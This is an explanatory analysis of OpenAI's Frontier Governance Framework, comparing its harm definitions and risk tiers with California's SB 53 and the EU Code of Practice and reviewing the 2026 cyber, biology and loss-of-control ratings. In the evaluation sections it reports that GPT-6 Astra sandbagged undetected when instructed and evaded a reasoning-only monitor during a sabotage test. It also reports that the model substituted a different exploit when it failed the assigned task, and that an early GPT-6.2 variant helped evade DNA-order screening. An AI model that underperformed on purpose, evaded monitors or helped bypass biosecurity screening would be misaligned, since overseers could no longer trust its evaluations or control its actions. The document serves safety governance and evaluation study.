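# OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework and how it answers California's SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice

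## What OpenAI published and the two laws it answers

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (FGF) is a 20-page public document that describes how the company assesses and limits the most serious risks from its most capable AI models. OpenAI published it on May 28, 2026, in response to rules in California and the European Union. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the largest AI developers to publish and follow such a framework since January 1, 2026. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. OpenAI has signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that explains how developers can show they are doing this.

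OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the framework required by California's statute. For the EU, it is only the public summary of a longer Safety and Security Framework, which goes to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. Californians can therefore compare OpenAI's conduct with the text that applies under their law, while the full framework that applies in the EU is confidential.

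The FGF has seven parts. Eleven of its twenty pages cover risk assessment and mitigation. They describe which risks OpenAI looks for, the "risk tiers" (descriptions of levels of model capability) it uses to judge them, when it will release a model, and what it does after an incident. Shorter parts cover model security, the reports OpenAI writes about each model, outside experts, internal responsibility, and changes to the FGF. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance with SB 53, and OpenAI Ireland Limited, whose board of directors oversees risk for EU purposes, is responsible for compliance with the Code of Practice.

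### The legal baseline and OpenAI's own policy

OpenAI had a public safety policy before either set of rules applied to it. Its Preparedness Framework (PF) dates from December 2023, and the company rewrote it in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the framework as a process for tracking and preparing for capabilities that could bring new risks of severe harm.

In its announcement of the FGF, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the PF "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and that the FGF applies relevant parts of that approach to specific regulatory duties. The FGF adds that the PF may define catastrophic risk differently, does not depend on the compute thresholds in the laws, and covers situations where OpenAI's practice goes beyond what the law requires.

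OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (PF) is only partly stricter than the two laws. It can reach a model too small for either law, but its definition of harm sets a far higher bar than SB 53's. Under the PF, harm is "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. SB 53 starts at 50 people and $1 billion. Even if "thousands" means only 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" only $200 billion, the PF's bar is 40 times as high for people and 200 times as high for money. OpenAI says in the same passage that its safeguards also address many lesser harms, and that it set the bar high so that the worst risks get proportionate attention.

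The PF also omits the risk that models could persuade or manipulate people, which the FGF includes. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it would stop assessing models for this risk before release, according to *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025).

The split between the documents matters in California because SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its own framework, and OpenAI has named the FGF as that framework. A promise that appears only in the PF is probably harder for the state to enforce, although SB 53 separately forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. The FGF refers readers to Appendix B of the PF for detail on how OpenAI governs deployment, and it is unclear whether that reference makes the appendix part of the binding framework.

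### SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. The statute, which AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) reproduces in full, applies to "frontier models". These are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications.

Anyone who has trained such a model, or begun to, is a "frontier developer". Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A "large frontier developer" is one whose gross revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large frontier developers have heavier duties, and only they need a framework.

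*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.Law, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and conspicuously publish its framework. The developer must describe how it "approaches" ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, third-party assessment and incident response. The section does not prescribe a threshold, test or safeguard, so a developer could in principle write a weak framework and fully comply with it.

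In the bill's findings, legislators noted that the major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. SB 53 makes publication mandatory, and a developer that departs from its own framework faces a civil penalty. The developer must also review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

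A developer may redact its framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe and justify each redaction, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. OpenAI marks no redactions in the FGF, so the twenty pages should be the complete framework under California law.

### The AI Act and the Code of Practice

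The European Commission's *Article 51* classifies a general-purpose model as one "with systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. The consolidated text of July 27, 2026, which incorporates that year's amendments to the AI Act, keeps this threshold.

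The EU threshold may soon change. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would pass it within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The Commission can amend the threshold by delegated act, and it can also designate a model below the threshold whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. SB 53 is less flexible. A state department will recommend updates to its definitions each year, starting by January 1, 2027, but the statute gives no official the power to cover a model below its threshold. Currently, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations falls under the EU presumption but outside SB 53.

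Providers of models with systemic risk owe four duties under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. They must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave);
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

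The Code of Practice explains what the article requires in practice, which the article itself leaves open. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, which had more than 1,400 participants, according to the European Commission. The code appeared on July 10, 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter, which the FGF answers, is only for providers of models with systemic risk.

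OpenAI announced in *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* that it intended to sign the code if the AI Board, which is made up of member-state representatives, approved the text. MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025) dates the announcement to July 11, the day after the code was published. On August 1 the Commission named about 26 first signatories, and Kroet (2025) listed OpenAI among them. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* still lists OpenAI as a signatory of all three chapters.

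Signing the code makes it easier for a provider to prove that it complies with the Act, but the Commission can still find that a signatory has broken the Act. Article 55 lets providers "rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard, a formal kind of European technical standard, exists. Only harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity, which means regulators will assume that a provider following them complies. CSET (2025), a policy research center at Georgetown University, went further than the legal texts and wrote that the code itself offers a "presumption of conformity". *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A provider that stays outside the code must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of complying.

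The chapter contains ten commitments, divided into more detailed "measures". Its central requirement is a cycle that a signatory must complete before it places a model on the market. The signatory identifies the systemic risks, analyzes each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the cycle. This is more demanding than SB 53's list of topics because it prescribes steps and forbids a signatory to proceed while the risks are unacceptable. CSET judged the chapter considerably more rigorous than the best industry practice of mid-2025, but noted that providers still decide, within the chapter's rules, how much risk to accept.

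It is fairly easy to match the FGF to the two sets of requirements, though OpenAI does not provide a key. The numbers in brackets refer to the ten SB 53 topics and the EU Code's ten commitments.

| Part of the FGF | SB 53 topic | Code of Practice commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Introduction | National and international standards (1); risks from internal use (10) | Adopting a framework (1) |
| 2.1–2.2 Risk identification and analysis | Assessing dangerous capabilities (2) | Identifying risks (2); analyzing them (3) |
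| 2.3–2.4 Acceptance of risk; risk tiers | Capability thresholds (2); review before release or extensive internal use (4) | Deciding whether risks are acceptable (4) |
| 2.5 Safety mitigations | Safeguards based on the assessments (3) | Safety mitigations (5) |
| 2.6 Incidents | Critical safety incidents (8) | Serious incident reporting (9) |
| 3. Security | Protecting the weights of unreleased models (7) | Security mitigations (6) |
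| 4. Model reporting | When a modified model needs new disclosures (part of 6) | Model Reports (7) |
| 5. External experts | Third-party assessment (5) | Outside evaluators (part of 3) |
| 6. Responsibility | Internal governance (9) | Allocating responsibility (8) |
| 7. Changes to the FGF | Revising the framework (6) | Updating the framework (1) |
| The FGF as a whole | Publishing the framework | Documentation and public summaries (10) |

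Because of this overlap, one document can serve both purposes, though the public text may differ from what the AI Office receives. A signatory must give the office unredacted access to its full framework within five business days of approving it internally. It has to publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, with material removed to protect safeguards and sensitive commercial information. CSET criticized this as giving outsiders too little to scrutinize.

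The code requires a signatory's full framework to estimate when the signatory will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far, and to justify that estimate. The published FGF contains no such forecast. OpenAI may well have given one to the AI Office without outsiders seeing it, since the code allows a summary to leave it out.

### Three definitions of harm

Everything in the FGF depends on which harms count. OpenAI uses "systemic" for both the catastrophic risks of SB 53 and the systemic risks of the AI Act, but the two laws define these risks quite differently.

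| | SB 53: "catastrophic risk" | AI Act and Code: "systemic risk" | FGF: "systemic risk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 | No number | "Greater than 50 fatalities", as an included case |
| Property | More than $1 billion in damage or loss | No number | $1 billion in damage or losses, as an included case |
| General test | A foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to such harm in a single incident | A risk specific to the most advanced capabilities, with significant impact on the EU market, that can spread at scale | "Foreseeable and material risks of severe harm" |
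| Kinds of risk | Expert-level help with a CBRN weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight; a model's escape from control | CBRN, loss of control, cyber offense and harmful manipulation, plus any others the provider identifies | CBRN, loss of control, cyber offense and harmful manipulation |

(CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The serious crimes in SB 53 are murder, assault, extortion and theft.)

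SB 53 also has exclusions that the other two lack. A risk does not count if it comes from information publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model, from lawful activity of the federal government, or from a model combined with other software where the model did not materially contribute to the harm. SB 53 also does not count a fall in a company's share value as property damage.

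Suppose attackers use expert-level help from a model to carry out a chemical attack that seriously injures 60 people and kills none. The risk of such an attack is catastrophic under SB 53, because serious injuries count toward the 50 and help with a chemical weapon is on the list. It also falls within the European CBRN category, which has no minimum number of victims. The FGF mentions only fatalities, so the attack does not reach its figure, and it is far below the PF's thousands.

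The FGF probably does not leave out a risk that California requires it to cover. OpenAI introduces the figure of 50 deaths with the word "including", so other harms can also count as severe. The FGF's introduction also says that "systemic" risks include catastrophic risks under SB 53, which incorporates the statute's wording, including its reference to injuries. The change from "death or serious injury" to "fatalities" looks more like loose drafting than an attempt to narrow the duty. Still, these are the only figures for harm in the FGF, and an employee or outside reader who used them as the test would apply the wrong threshold.

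Suppose instead that a criminal gang uses a model to find software flaws and write attack code, directs it at every step, and causes $2 billion in damage to factories. The risk fits the EU Code's cyber category, and it fits the FGF in both category and amount of damage. But it seems to fall outside SB 53, under which a cyberattack counts only if the model acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If the gang only picked a target and left the model to do the rest, a court might well decide that the gang's involvement wasn't "meaningful" and that SB 53 covers the risk.

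SB 53 does not cover covert campaigns to swing elections, which need not kill anyone or damage any property. The EU code and OpenAI's FGF both list such campaigns among the dangers of harmful manipulation.

The European definition extends beyond its four named risks. Samwald and colleagues require signatories to look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Their examples include major accidents, public mental health, discrimination and the concentration of power. OpenAI says that its definition "currently addresses" the four named categories, and it lists no fifth. The European Commission seems to intend a wider scope, since its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists threats to fundamental rights alongside the four as a danger that providers must address.

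### The dates, and a letter to Sacramento

The two sets of rules took effect in stages over about a year, and the FGF came late in the sequence:

- **August 2, 2025:** the AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models begin to apply, without enforcement powers for the Commission.
- **September 29, 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53.
- **January 1, 2026:** SB 53 takes effect.
- **May 28, 2026:** OpenAI publishes the FGF.
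- **August 2, 2026:** the Commission gains its enforcement powers over general-purpose models.
- **August 2, 2027:** models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025 must comply as well.

The EU kept August 2, 2026 as the date for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, although it postponed other parts of the Act. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus moved the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products. On August 3, 2026, the Commission confirmed that the AI Office could now enforce the general-purpose rules. Daily practice may change less than the date suggests. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* states that the AI Office still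 prefers to start with technical "compliance dialogues" with providers, which began in the first year, and keeps its formal powers in reserve.

The AI Office had promised that, for the first year, it would treat signatories of the Code that did not implement every commitment immediately as acting in good faith. OpenAI published the FGF about nine weeks before that period ended. SB 53 had no comparable grace period, and the FGF appeared almost five months after the law's obligations began. OpenAI may still have had a framework in the meantime, because the PF was already public and SB 53 does not require a document written specially for the purpose.

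OpenAI had hoped to avoid separate Californian rules. On August 11, 2025, while SB 53 was still before the legislature, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer sent Newsom a letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). It asked California to treat developers as meeting state requirements once they signed a parallel framework such as the EU code, or entered a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. OpenAI had signed the EU code and had a commitment with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests frontier models for national security risks. Lehane argued that duplicate rules would slow American companies while Chinese ones ignored them, and that a state cannot run tests that need classified information and national security expertise.

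The point about testing has some force. OpenAI concedes in the FGF that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons risks outside a classified setting. But the letter's remedy was much broader than the problem. California would have accepted a signature as compliance, though even under EU law, adhering to the code does not settle whether a company complies. A federal testing agreement also does not by itself give the public a framework to read, which is the main thing SB 53 provides.

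The legislature adopted only a small part of the idea. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer may then meet California's reporting duty by following the federal standard, but violates SB 53 if it fails to meet that standard. The provision does not cover the duty to publish a framework or mention foreign codes.

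OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), published within a week after the FGF, proposes a national framework that builds on the "emerging consensus" in state frontier safety laws, with a stronger CAISI as the main federal institution. The Institute for Security and Technology described the plan as "reverse federalism", which would write SB 53 and similar laws from New York and Illinois into federal law. OpenAI still preferred a single set of rules, as it had in the letter to Newsom, but it now wanted California's statute to be one of the sources.

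## How a model is placed in a risk tier for cyber, CBRN and loss of control

The FGF has three risk tiers each for cyber offense, CBRN and loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation. OpenAI reviews the tiers when it judges whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable for release.

### From threat model to judgment

The procedure starts with threat models, which are accounts of how an attacker, or the model itself, could cause severe harm and what currently stands in the way. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the model it released that September, OpenAI says it thinks a main obstacle for biological attackers with little training is practical laboratory skill, especially the kind people learn by doing and rarely write down. For cybersecurity, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI studied past incidents that involved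 severe harm and found that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery.

Next, OpenAI runs "scalable evaluations" before deployment on every model within the FGF's scope. These tests are proxies for real dangers that nobody can safely recreate. For each test, OpenAI decides in advance what score would suggest that a model may have reached a new tier.

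OpenAI reports the biology results for GPT-6 Astra, for example, by the PF's two capability levels, "High" and "Critical". A High model significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. A Critical model could create a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must have safeguards even during its development. In biology, High corresponds to the FGF's Tier 2 and Critical to Tier 3.

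| Test | Level | Preset score | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | High | 31% | 63.11% |
| Correcting errors in published lab protocols | High | 54% | 45.37% |
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | High | 80% | 90.00% |
| Correcting errors in unpublished protocols | High | 36.4% | 63.46% |
| Predicting how well variants of a viral vector package | Critical | 0.600 | 0.528 |
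| Predicting the effect of mutations in a human protein | Critical | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Ranking how well coronaviruses enter cells | Critical | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Predicting how a bacterial virus and its host's DNA evolve (lower is better) | Critical | 9.40 | 12.58 |

(The High scores count refusals as correct answers. The Critical scores are the best that any tested version of the model achieved.)

The preset scores for High are based on how human experts performed. The virology score, for example, is roughly what the 80th percentile of 36 virologists achieved. OpenAI chose the scores for Critical without such a baseline, after internal discussion and advice from outside experts, and wrote that a threshold was difficult to set for three of the four.

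Slower and more expensive checks follow. They include red-teaming, in which specialists try to draw out dangerous abilities, and tests by outside organizations. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's security experts told the model to attack a widely used browser and an operating system, but were not allowed to suggest how. Irregular, a security lab, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, ran their own tests.

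SecureBio also tested the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on November 17, 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), it gained access on October 26 and delivered its final report four days before the launch. SecureBio found mixed changes in biological ability and no distinct step up. It also found that an early variant, tested with separate safety classifiers switched off, rarely refused to help evade the screening of orders for dangerous genetic material. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused every such request.

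Finally, OpenAI makes a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". It has no formula for turning scores into a tier, and it has weighed them differently in different fields. In February 2026 it treated all three cyber tests as necessary for a High rating, so GPT-5.2-Codex, which fell short on consistency, stayed below High. In September GPT-6 Astra fell short on one of the four biology tests for High, and OpenAI still rated it High as a precaution. There may be good reasons for the difference, but an outsider could not have worked out the ratings from the scores alone.

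### What a test score can prove

Failing a stand-in test can be stronger evidence about a model's risk tier than passing one. Suppose a serious cyberattack requires the skill to find flaws in ordinary web applications. If a model lacks that skill, OpenAI can rule out the tier. A model with the skill may still lack everything else the attack requires, so OpenAI writes in the FGF that passing such a test does not establish that a model has reached the threshold.

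The three cyber tests of February 2026 had clear gaps. One consisted of hacking puzzles with pre-scripted solutions, another covered only web applications, and the third used simulated networks without defenders who might notice an intruder. OpenAI therefore called excellent results on all three "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating.

A model can also score well by recalling material from its training. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build a working attack from a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine. In one task, the model failed to exploit the given flaw, so it recalled a different known flaw and used that instead. OpenAI concluded that such contamination may have inflated the results, and built a new test from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff.

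A low score rules out a tier only if the model performed as well as it could. Better prompts, better tools or more time might raise the score, so OpenAI treats a single result as a lower bound on the model's ability. Refusals can also lower a score. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.33% on the test of unwritten laboratory knowledge, below the preset threshold of 80%, but it had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct, the score rose to 90%. A short time limit can hide ability too, since the model needed 29 hours for its first successful attack on the browser, and experts who stopped after a day would have recorded a failure.

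Deliberate underperformance by a model, called "sandbagging", is harder to correct for. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to sandbag, it could escape detection even by monitors built to catch this. This doesn't show that the model sandbags without being told to, but its ability to do so undetected makes a low score weaker evidence of low capability.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 PF, argued that testing should give developers an upper bound on how dangerous a model could be, not a lower bound. To get one, they must add a safety buffer to the test results, based on a cautious estimate of what better testing would reveal. The PF mentioned no such buffer.

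In the FGF, OpenAI does promise "appropriate safety margins", which the Code of Practice also requires. Its only example is that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence, as it did with GPT-5.3-Codex in cybersecurity. This is a sensible way to settle doubts, but it depends on somebody deciding, case by case, that enough doubt remains. The critic wanted a numerical buffer, so that if a score of 60% marked the danger point, strict safeguards might start at 50%.

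### The nine tiers

The table puts the tiers in plain words and gives the nearest level in the PF.

| Tier | What the model can do | Nearest PF level |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber 1 | Offers no more than public sources do, or gives useful technical help to a live attack that uses known methods | None |
| Cyber 2 | Lets small organizations attack on a much larger scale, for instance by automating whole attacks on fairly well-protected targets, or the search for useful flaws | High, with additions |
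| Cyber 3 | Finds unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and builds working attacks without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal | Critical, almost word for word |
| CBRN 1 | Gives little advantage over a search engine, or a small boost to experts | None |
| CBRN 2 | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help toward a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | High, almost word for word |
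| CBRN 3 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, when connected to equipment, makes a biological threat without human help | Critical, word for word |
| Loss of control 1 | Completes complex tasks reliably but below expert level, and deceives only in narrow tests with heavy prompting | None |
| Loss of control 2 | Roughly matches an expert on long, complex tasks, and can reliably evade several kinds of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning | None |
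| Loss of control 3 | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and is so stealthy that monitoring cannot reliably rule out that it is evading human control | None |

The definition of the top cyber tier is the same as that of Critical in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, except for one "the" and one hyphen. Cyber Tier 2 differs more from the framework's definition of High. OpenAI added that the model gives a substantial boost "to small organizations", which could exclude a model that mainly helps lone hackers or governments. OpenAI's examples for the tier also include consistent operations that scale damage or avoid discovery, one of the three skills from its study of past incidents.

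The critic of the Preparedness Framework (PF) called its High cyber threshold vague and worried about its emphasis on automation, because AI could make human hackers far more effective before it automates their work. The FGF has the same problem, although automation is only an example in Tier 2, so OpenAI could place a model there without it. Tier 1, the lowest cyber tier, already covers "material technical assistance" to active operations, such as coordinated campaigns against multiple organizations, so a model in that tier is not necessarily harmless.

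OpenAI largely wrote the loss-of-control tiers from scratch. The closest category in the Preparedness Framework is AI self-improvement, which measures how much a model speeds up AI research. A model is High if, compared with 2024, it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It is Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

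None of this appears in the FGF's tiers, which describe general competence and the ability to evade detection. These tiers are closer to the PF's "research categories", such as sandbagging and undermining safeguards, which OpenAI studies but does not yet consider ready for formal thresholds. OpenAI calls the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory" except for risks related to self-improvement, but no tier mentions self-improvement. OpenAI may be relying on the PF's levels for that risk, but it doesn't say so.

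The PF also lists a response for each level in each category. At Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The FGF has no such list for its tiers, although the EU Code of Practice requires a signatory's full framework to describe, in general terms, the safeguards needed at each tier. OpenAI may have put that description in the confidential version.

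### Nuclear and radiological risk

Although CBRN includes nuclear and radiological threats, Tiers 2 and 3 cover only biological and chemical ones. The FGF says that OpenAI builds safeguards mainly against those two, and that it prioritizes biological tests because biological threats could do more damage.

OpenAI gives two reasons for leaving nuclear weapons out of the tiers. Much of the necessary knowledge is classified, which limits what OpenAI can study. Anyone building a weapon would also need fissile material and specialized equipment, which are very hard to get. OpenAI promises to keep developing threat models and to consult national security experts. Its Preparedness Framework likewise lists nuclear and radiological threats only as a research category. If a model showed such abilities, OpenAI would strengthen its safeguards in consultation with the US government.

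These reasons are fairly strong for nuclear weapons, but much weaker for radiological ones. A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, so its maker needs neither fissile material nor a warhead design. OpenAI gives no separate reason for leaving out radiological weapons. The Code partly addresses the secrecy problem by including "proxy evaluations for classified materials" among its examples of suitable tests. A developer could use stand-in questions that test the relevant skills without revealing secrets, much as OpenAI already does in biology.

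### Are the tiers measurable?

Measure 4.1 of the Code requires risk tiers to be measurable and defined in terms of model capabilities, and at least one must be a tier "that has not been reached by the model". Signatories must use tiers for the four risks that they all have to assess. SB 53 sets no such conditions.

OpenAI says that its cyber system "seeks to quantify" capabilities and that its CBRN system "quantifies" them. In fact, none of the nine descriptions contains a score, a rate or a count. The only number is the year 2021, in CBRN Tier 2. The tiers do vary in how easily somebody could test them:

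- **CBRN Tier 2** comes closest to a measurable quantity. Researchers could give one group of novices the model and another the tools of 2021, and compare the results. But OpenAI does not define "meaningful" help. The critic of the PF noted that the same wording could refer to 0.01% of novices or to all of them.
- **Cyber Tier 3 and CBRN Tier 3** describe events that either happen or don't, such as a working attack on an unknown flaw. Testers can check each event, but OpenAI gives no figure for how many systems count as "many".
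- **Cyber Tier 2** mixes events that testers can check, such as an automated attack, with a "substantial" boost to small organizations, which OpenAI does not define.
- **Loss of control Tiers 2 and 3** partly depend on how often a model escapes detection. Testers can measure this, but OpenAI does not say what rate counts as "reliably".
- **The three lowest tiers** rest on description, with phrases such as "minimal advantage" and "basic situational awareness".

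This may still satisfy the Code, which accepts qualitative estimates elsewhere. A tier can count as "measurable" if a test for it exists, even if the tier itself contains no number. OpenAI does use numbers, as the biology scores show, but it keeps them in system cards, where it can change them from one model to the next. By September 2026 it had retired two of the three cyber tests from February because models had become too good at them. Replacing such tests is good practice, but it means the same tier can require different scores at different times.

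### The cyber ratings of 2026

Cybersecurity is where OpenAI's models moved furthest in 2026.

| Model | Cyber level | Date | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | High | February 5 | Could not rule High out |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | By August 7 | Assessed at High, not Critical |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | September 1 | Could not rule Critical out on August 7; later concluded that the model meets it |
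| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical | November 17 | Same level as GPT-6 Astra |

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, was the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. It succeeded in 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, up from 8 for its predecessor, and was the first model to reach the preset scores on all three cyber tests. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence of High capability, and Irregular's results gave some reason for doubt because the model solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, a test of long, multi-step attacks. The rating later led to a dispute over whether OpenAI had applied the right safeguards.

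OpenAI made a similar precautionary decision about GPT-6 Astra. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it paused internal Astra work that did not meet its new security requirements. On September 1, it wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed the model met the Critical threshold.

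The best evidence for the finding came from tests by OpenAI's own experts. GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in the browser and turned them into a working attack. The attack first worked on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, but the model adapted it to the official release in another 12 hours. It also found a way to take full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

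Irregular's results were more mixed. According to its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63% of the easy challenges in FrontierCyber, a set of attacks on real software and hardware, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the seven "Elite" challenges, and according to OpenAI's system card, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. On CyScenarioBench, GPT-6 Astra solved nine of ten challenges at least once, while GPT-5.3-Codex had solved none in February.

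It is debatable whether this amounts to attacks on "many" hardened systems. OpenAI's experts tested only one browser and one operating system, but Irregular's successes involved previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, which makes the rating reasonable. A model can also qualify as Critical by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

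The UK government's AI Security Institute has since published results that bear on this alternative, from tests on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. Zero Energy's designers did not deliberately plant a way in, and it has stronger security controls than an earlier simulation that an AI model first defeated in April 2026. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both models compromised the network without human help in every completed run. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 it completed (an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth), and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

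The models had some advantages a real attacker would lack. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing.

Switching off the safeguards is right for a tier rating, because the tiers describe what a model can do, regardless of what its developer allows. But the results are therefore little evidence of what a member of the public could do with the released model. The lack of defenders is a more serious limitation, because the FGF's examples for Cyber Tier 3 include "resilience and adaptation to hardened security defenses". Zero Energy tested whether the models could get past security controls, but not whether they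 could outmaneuver people trying to stop them. Even so, the gap between the two Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol is hard to explain without a large increase in ability.

### Is any tier left?

In May 2026, the cyber tiers met the Code's requirement for a tier that no model had reached, since no OpenAI model was rated above High. GPT-6 Astra has since reached Critical, which OpenAI defines the same way as Cyber Tier 3. The published FGF has no Tier 4, so its cyber tiers no longer seem to satisfy Measure 4.1 for either Astra model.

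One possible answer is that the confidential framework contains a higher tier. OpenAI could also argue that a model can be Critical under the PF without reaching Tier 3, perhaps by pointing to Irregular's failed attacks on fully hardened targets. That argument would be awkward because OpenAI would have to interpret the same words in two ways.

OpenAI uses tiers to notice when a model has become dangerous enough to need new safeguards. Because there is no cyber tier above Tier 3, a model far more capable than GPT-6 Astra would get the same rating, which would prompt no new review. The Code also requires OpenAI to forecast when its models will exceed their current tier, which it can't do without a higher one. Such a tier would not be hard to write. It could be based on the Elite challenges, fully hardened targets and networks with active defenders, which OpenAI's models have not yet beaten,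 or have not yet faced, in these tests.

Models have not yet reached the top tier for the other two risks. In biology, GPT-6 Astra did not cross the preset threshold on any of the four tests for the Critical level. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is also High, not Critical, in that category. OpenAI's models therefore appear not to have reached CBRN Tier 3, at least for biological threats. OpenAI uses its biological tests to rate chemical risk too.

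The model's tier for loss of control is less clear. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to sabotage a simulated version of OpenAI's own systems, the model was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading a monitor that could see only its written reasoning, but it almost never evaded a specialized monitor that could also see its actions. These results fit part of Tier 2 but fall short of Tier 3, in which no monitoring is reliable. Under its own precautionary standard, OpenAI might have trouble ruling out Tier 2.

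OpenAI's system cards rate models by the PF's levels, not the FGF's tiers. The GPT-6 Astra card and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) both rate biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Readers can convert the levels to tiers in cybersecurity and biology because the definitions match. They can't use the self-improvement ratings to place a model in a loss-of-control tier. GPT-6 Astra was below High in self-improvement and GPT-6.2 Astra reached High two months later, but neither rating shows how well the model can escape monitoring.

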